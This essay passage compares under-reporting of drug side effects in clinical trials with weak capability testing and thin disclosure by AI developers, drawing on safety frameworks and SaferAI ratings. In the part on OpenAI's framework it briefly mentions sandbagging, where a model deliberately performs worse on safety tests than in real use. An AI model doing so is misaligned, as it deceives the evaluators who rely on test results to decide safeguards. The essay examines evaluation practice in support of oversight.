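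Researchers can answer that by randomly assigning some people to work without the model. Hong and colleagues ran such a study, published in February 2026, with novices in laboratory biology and AI models from mid-2025. Subtracting the success rate of the group without the model from that of the group with it estimates what the model adds, much as subtracting the placebo rate does for a drug.

The match with a placebo is imperfect, because participants know whether they have an AI model. Those without one may try less hard, or look harder for other help. The result also depends on how well people use the model. A novice may get much less from it than an expert tester with a good harness, so a small difference between the groups doesn't rule out a larger one among more skilled users.

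## Who decides how hard to look, and what they disclose

A drug's manufacturer usually runs the trials that lead to its approval, so it also decides how staff will ask about side effects. AI developers likewise test their own models for dangerous capabilities before release and decide how much effort to put into the tests. Finding fewer problems makes either product easier to sell. That gives companies a reason to choose methods that find little, though it doesn't prove that they do. Readers can allow for a weak method only if the company tells them what method it used.

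### Missing methods in trial reports

Loke and Derry (2001), in *Reporting of adverse drug reactions in randomised controlled trials*, checked reports of 185 drug trials published in seven general medical journals in 1997. Twenty-five did not mention side effects. Another 104 included symptoms that patients had described, but only 18 of these (17%) explained how staff had recorded them, for example with a diary or a checklist. For events that doctors diagnosed, such as bleeding in the gut, 14 of 95 reports (15%) explained how the doctors had looked for them. For side effects that require a laboratory test or a scan, 37 of 68 reports (54%) explained the method.

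Many of the other researchers wrote only that they had assessed patients routinely, which could mean anything from going through a checklist to waiting for complaints. Loke and Derry illustrate the problem with a Norwegian survey of 2,586 people with high blood pressure. The rate of side effects was 16% from spontaneous reports, 24% from a general question and 62% from specific questions. If one trial finds side effects in 20% of patients and a trial of a rival drug finds them in 60%, a reader who doesn't know how the patients were asked can't tell whether the drugs differ or only the questions do.

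Nearly twenty years later, Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, examined 184 trial reports that four leading journals published in 2015 and 2016. Of these, 38% gave no method for collecting adverse events. The other 62% mentioned some form of passive collection, but only 29% of all the reports described the questions, questionnaires or diaries that staff used.

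That is better than the 15% to 17% for 1997, but the two reviews counted different things, so it is hard to know how much the reporting improved. Both reviews covered only prominent journals. Phillips and colleagues, who expect practice to be worse elsewhere, chose theirs partly because these journals check the statistics of the papers they publish.

The CONSORT group, which produces guidelines for reporting trials, had already published an extension on harms in 2004. None of the 184 reports cited it. Researchers can follow a guideline without citing it, but most of these reports left out even basic facts about how staff had questioned patients.

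### Rules for which events to publish

Patients leave out many symptoms when staff ask an open question, and researchers then leave out many of the events that patients did mention. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues studied the researchers' omissions in 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and seven of quetiapine for bipolar depression. For eight of the trials, they had the clinical study report, a long document that the manufacturer writes for regulators, which appeared to list every adverse event. No journal article or other public source on any of the 28 trials listed every event that staff had collected passively.

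The researchers who wrote the public accounts had often used a rule to decide which events to include. A rule might require that an event occurred in at least 5% of patients, or that it was twice as common on the drug as on placebo. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues combined the conditions they found into 45 possible rules and applied each one to the full lists. In one quetiapine trial, the choice of rule made an enormous difference:

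| Rule for publication | Types of event that qualify |
|---|---|
| Publish everything | 316 |
| At least 1% of patients in any group | 126 |
| At least 2% of patients in any group | 67 |
| At least 10% of patients on quetiapine, and twice the placebo rate | 5 |

Every public source on this trial that gave its rule for which events to report had used the strictest one. Some filtering is reasonable, because 190 of the 316 types of event affected fewer than 1% of patients in every group, and many of those were probably ordinary illnesses. But the strictest rule also excluded 62 types that affected at least 2% of patients in at least one group.

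Such a rule can exclude a common side effect whichever way staff ask about it. The invented drug from the earlier comparison of an open question and a checklist raises the true rate of a symptom from 10% to 30%. With the open question, 5.2% of patients on the drug report the symptom, which is more than twice the 2.4% on placebo but below the 10% threshold. With the checklist, 37.5% report it, which is above the threshold but less than twice the 22.5% on placebo. Researchers applying the rule would publish neither count, although the drug causes the symptom in 20 of every 100 patients.

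Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found researchers using these rules only for passively collected events. Researchers also selectively reported events that staff had recorded systematically for every patient, but in other ways. A drug may therefore appear safer when its makers rely on open questions, since patients mention fewer symptoms and researchers publish fewer of the ones they mention.

A researcher who picks the rule for which side effects to report after seeing the results can pick one that hides an unwelcome side effect. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had set the rules in advance, even though the manufacturers' documents included the trial protocols. This doesn't show that anyone chose a rule to hide a side effect. But the rules varied between accounts of the same trial, and one public source omitted events that its own rule should have included.

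The practice is common in other fields of medicine. Phillips and colleagues found that 89% of the reports they reviewed gave only some of the adverse events that researchers had collected. About a quarter included only events above a certain frequency, although the CONSORT extension discourages this. Others included only events that were serious, severe or, in the researchers' judgement, related to the treatment. In 3% of the reports, the reviewers couldn't work out how the researchers had chosen which events to report.

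Setting the rule in advance would prevent researchers from choosing it to suit the results, but events below the threshold would still go unreported. Someone who pooled several trials would find a side effect only in the reports where it happened to pass the threshold. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues therefore want researchers to make the data on all adverse events public. This would recover the events that reports leave out, but not the symptoms that patients never mentioned.

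### What AI developers promise

After a summit on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which set out their testing policies and explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026) for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. A framework typically sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them, so a low test score can spare the company expense and delay.

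According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the twelve companies it covers address capability elicitation. These seven, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make different promises.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to "measure the full extent of model capabilities" during development and before release. To deal with sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use, OpenAI proposes to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Because it releases models often, the company wants to run quick tests on each release and deeper ones at intervals to check that the quick tests still work.

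OpenAI still uses this framework. When it published a separate document in May 2026 on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. A company can promise to look as hard as possible without saying which tasks it will set or what score would worry it.

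Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a more cautious promise. The company will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that it tests the kinds of system people are likely to build with the model. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. The company decides what is appropriate, and the wording sets no minimum budget or number of attempts.

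Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, so it wants its evaluations to err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for models that speed up AI research, because it expects nobody else to try much harder than it already does to elicit their capabilities. For these models, it may also judge the risk from its own progress.

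That exception fits the argument about incentives. Google DeepMind wants its models to be good at AI research, which gives it a commercial reason to get as much out of them as it can. It has no such reason to find out how well a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, so it must make a deliberate effort to test that kind of skill.

By Stelling and colleagues' assessment, Anthropic recognised in its policy that tests should match what realistic attackers could do, and it took account of widely available ways to improve a model after training. It committed to repeat its tests at fixed intervals and whenever training had used a certain amount of extra computing, but it gave no figures for how much effort each test would involve. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that no longer commits it to pause development unilaterally.

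### How the promises score

Stelling and colleagues rated each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To get full marks on elicitation, a company has to explain why its tests will bring out at least as much of the model's capability as an attacker could. For example, it might test a copy of the model that it has trained further on the dangerous task, or one without safety training, and state how much computing power it used.

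The table shows the scores of the three developers on this and related criteria.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation matches what attackers could do | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Regular schedule for repeating tests | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Allowance for later improvements to a model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Outsiders review the test methods | 10% | 10% | 10% |
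| Outsiders repeat the tests | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Company shares the results | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Company lets outsiders report freely | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI has the highest elicitation score of the twelve companies. xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. METR separately found no mention of elicitation in the same five companies' frameworks, so the two readings match on which companies made any promise about it.

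The scores measure what a company has written, and Stelling and colleagues warn that its practice may be better or worse. OpenAI, for example, scored zero for a regular schedule for repeating its tests, though it promises to measure dangerous capabilities with each major release. The ratings also involve judgement, and two of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. Google DeepMind's scores are for the version before the one described above, and Anthropic's are for a policy it has replaced.

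The overall scores, which range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, are a poor guide to how hard a company tests. Under the weights Stelling and colleagues use, the elicitation criterion makes up only 1.5% of the total, so a company that promised nothing about elicitation would lose at most 1.5 percentage points.

A schedule for retesting matters because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months for this reason. But ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as a fall in the cost of drawing out a model's abilities.

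All twelve companies scored zero on the last criterion in the table because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. Without that commitment, a company can invite outsiders to test a model and still influence what the public learns from them.

Outside audits do not necessarily check whether a company's tests were hard enough. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises a yearly external audit of whether it has followed its framework. Anthropic's policy provided for a similar review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that the company had run its tests without considering their difficulty. Final decisions also rest mainly with the companies' own leaders. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of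 the board oversees the result. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

New laws give these promises more force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because California's law holds companies to their own words, it also gives them a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

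Some promises had already become weaker. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards by trying to break them. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such specialists fuller copies of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its public documents while its internal practice improves, but if it doesn't explain the change, outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

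### The charge of weak testing

In 2025, critics charged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were underestimating their models by testing them too weakly, and that they disclosed too little for anyone else to judge by how much. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from the model before it. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks, which exceeded Anthropic's score for that model by ten times the difference between the two models.

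Counting only one attempt can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. In the most extreme example, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the score rose from 5% to 100%. The critics argued that Meta's low score had been no reason to call the model safe, though they did not think it was dangerous.

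These are hand-picked cases, and most of the relevant information is private, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also have different implications. Google DeepMind corrected its own figure, which suggests it wasn't determined to keep the figure low. METR may have given the older Claude model more time or better tools than Anthropic could reasonably have provided for every test.

The critics also complained that companies didn't say what result would change their minds. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four published biology tests, yet the company judged it below the level that requires extra safeguards and did not explain why. More testing would not have helped readers, because they didn't know what OpenAI would count as a bad result.

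The frameworks partly answer this. Google DeepMind accepts that others may test harder and says its evaluations must therefore be conservative, while OpenAI defends quick tests as necessary when releases are frequent. To judge whether these answers are good enough, outsiders need to know how conservative the evaluations are and how often the deeper tests take place.

Developers seem to be disclosing less in general. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an index that rates how open AI companies are about their models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over the last two editions.

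### Weak tests by people with nothing to sell

In the same audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found that academic AI researchers often test weak models too, although few of them gain from making a model look harmless. The audit used an index of general ability to compare the model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that Anthropic released later. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year.

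The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the researchers ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the other dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for all papers could be higher. On either figure, the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best available.

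Some of the gap comes from researchers who choose the smaller model in a family when a stronger version is already available. A medical researcher might test GPT-4o mini without tools or web search and conclude that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper might then report that AI can't diagnose patients, leaving out the details of the test. Abstracts are the most likely place for these details to be omitted. Only 2.2% of the abstracts on models with a reasoning setting disclosed whether it was on, compared with about a fifth of the full papers.

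Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that slow publication and limited access to the best models may be to blame, but they did not test either explanation. They don't accuse these researchers of bad faith. They want researchers to complete a 13-item checklist about the model and its settings, and journals to enforce it. They also want funders to make disclosure a condition of grants and to pay for access to better models.

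Academics can have their own interests, since a striking failure may attract more readers than a modest success. But that interest is much weaker than a developer's need to release its product. If academics also test weakly and leave out the details, then a company's weak testing is not enough to show that it wanted a low score.

### Motive or cost

Timing, as well as money, may give developers a motive to look less hard. A high count has immediate consequences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The harm from a missed danger comes later, if at all, and falls largely on other people.

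Competition gives developers another reason not to test hard. A developer that tests harder than its rivals may be the only one to delay a release. Stelling and colleagues point out that several companies measure their own risk against what others do. Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, allowed it to consider weakening its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. A company that judges risk this way gains little by being the first to discover a danger.

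However, thorough testing is expensive, whether it means longer interviews with patients or repeated runs of an AI model. Missing a danger can also hurt the company responsible. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Such quick disclosure suggests that the company cared about more than keeping its counts low.

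Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the same finding, and an incident involving the company's models and the AI company Hugging Face, as reasons to speed up work on monitoring and containing models during training. Problems found late in development can force a company to change its plans at a bad time, so it has some interest in finding them early.

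But one announcement is limited evidence. Skill at hacking also helps defend networks, and a model with "critical" abilities sounds impressive to customers. A high count may therefore harm an AI developer less than a high rate of side effects harms a drug company.

A drug company that believes its product is safer than its rivals' may want everyone to look harder for side effects. In five of the vortioxetine trials that used a questionnaire about sexual function, some patients took the older drug duloxetine, so a sensitive method gave vortioxetine a chance to look better by comparison.

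Researchers could separate motive from cost by comparing how hard the same company works when it wants a high score and when it wants a low one. OpenAI investigated why its model had done badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. If it examines low scores on weapons tests just as closely, the motive argument is much weaker. To check this, outsiders would need to know the budget, number of attempts and tools used for each kind of test.

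Drug trials already provide a rough version of this comparison. In the antidepressant trials of young people, companies measured depression with structured scales but mostly waited for patients to report suicidal thoughts as adverse events. The companies evidently had the resources for structured questions, but a trial has one main benefit to measure and hundreds of possible harms, so the difference may reflect priorities as much as a wish to avoid bad news.

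Comparing testers with different interests but the same resources would also help. More than half of the trials Phillips and colleagues reviewed had some industry funding. If the industry-funded trials used open questions more often than the others, after allowing for size and subject, that would point to motive. For AI models, an independent group could repeat a company's tests with the same budget. If the group's scores were much higher, lack of money could not explain the company's lower scores, although lack of skill still might.

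Paying for the tests would help show whether cost limits testing. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders give academics free access to the best models. If researchers with free access still tested weaker models, cost was not what held them back. A government could offer to pay for developers' tests and see who declined. If companies tested less thoroughly when a model's early scores approached a dangerous level, that would also suggest a reason other than cost, since a test costs the same however close the model is to the threshold.

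Effort is a poor excuse for not disclosing the method, since a researcher can state the question that staff asked in one sentence. Loke and Derry reject the defence that journals lack space, because half of the trial reports devoted less than 6% of their results and discussion to side effects. AI developers have a better reason for secrecy, since some details of a weapons test could help an attacker, but the number of attempts or the size of the budget would help little. Academics with nothing to sell often leave out such details too, so much of the omission is probably habit, which journals and regulators could change by requiring the information.

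Habit less convincingly explains the companies' refusal to promise outside testers the freedom to work as they see fit. Making that promise would take almost no effort, and a company could still ask testers to remove information that would help an attacker, without gaining a veto over their conclusions. If a developer made the promise, and outsiders with a similar budget then got the same scores as its own staff, it would be much harder to suspect the developer of having wanted a low score.
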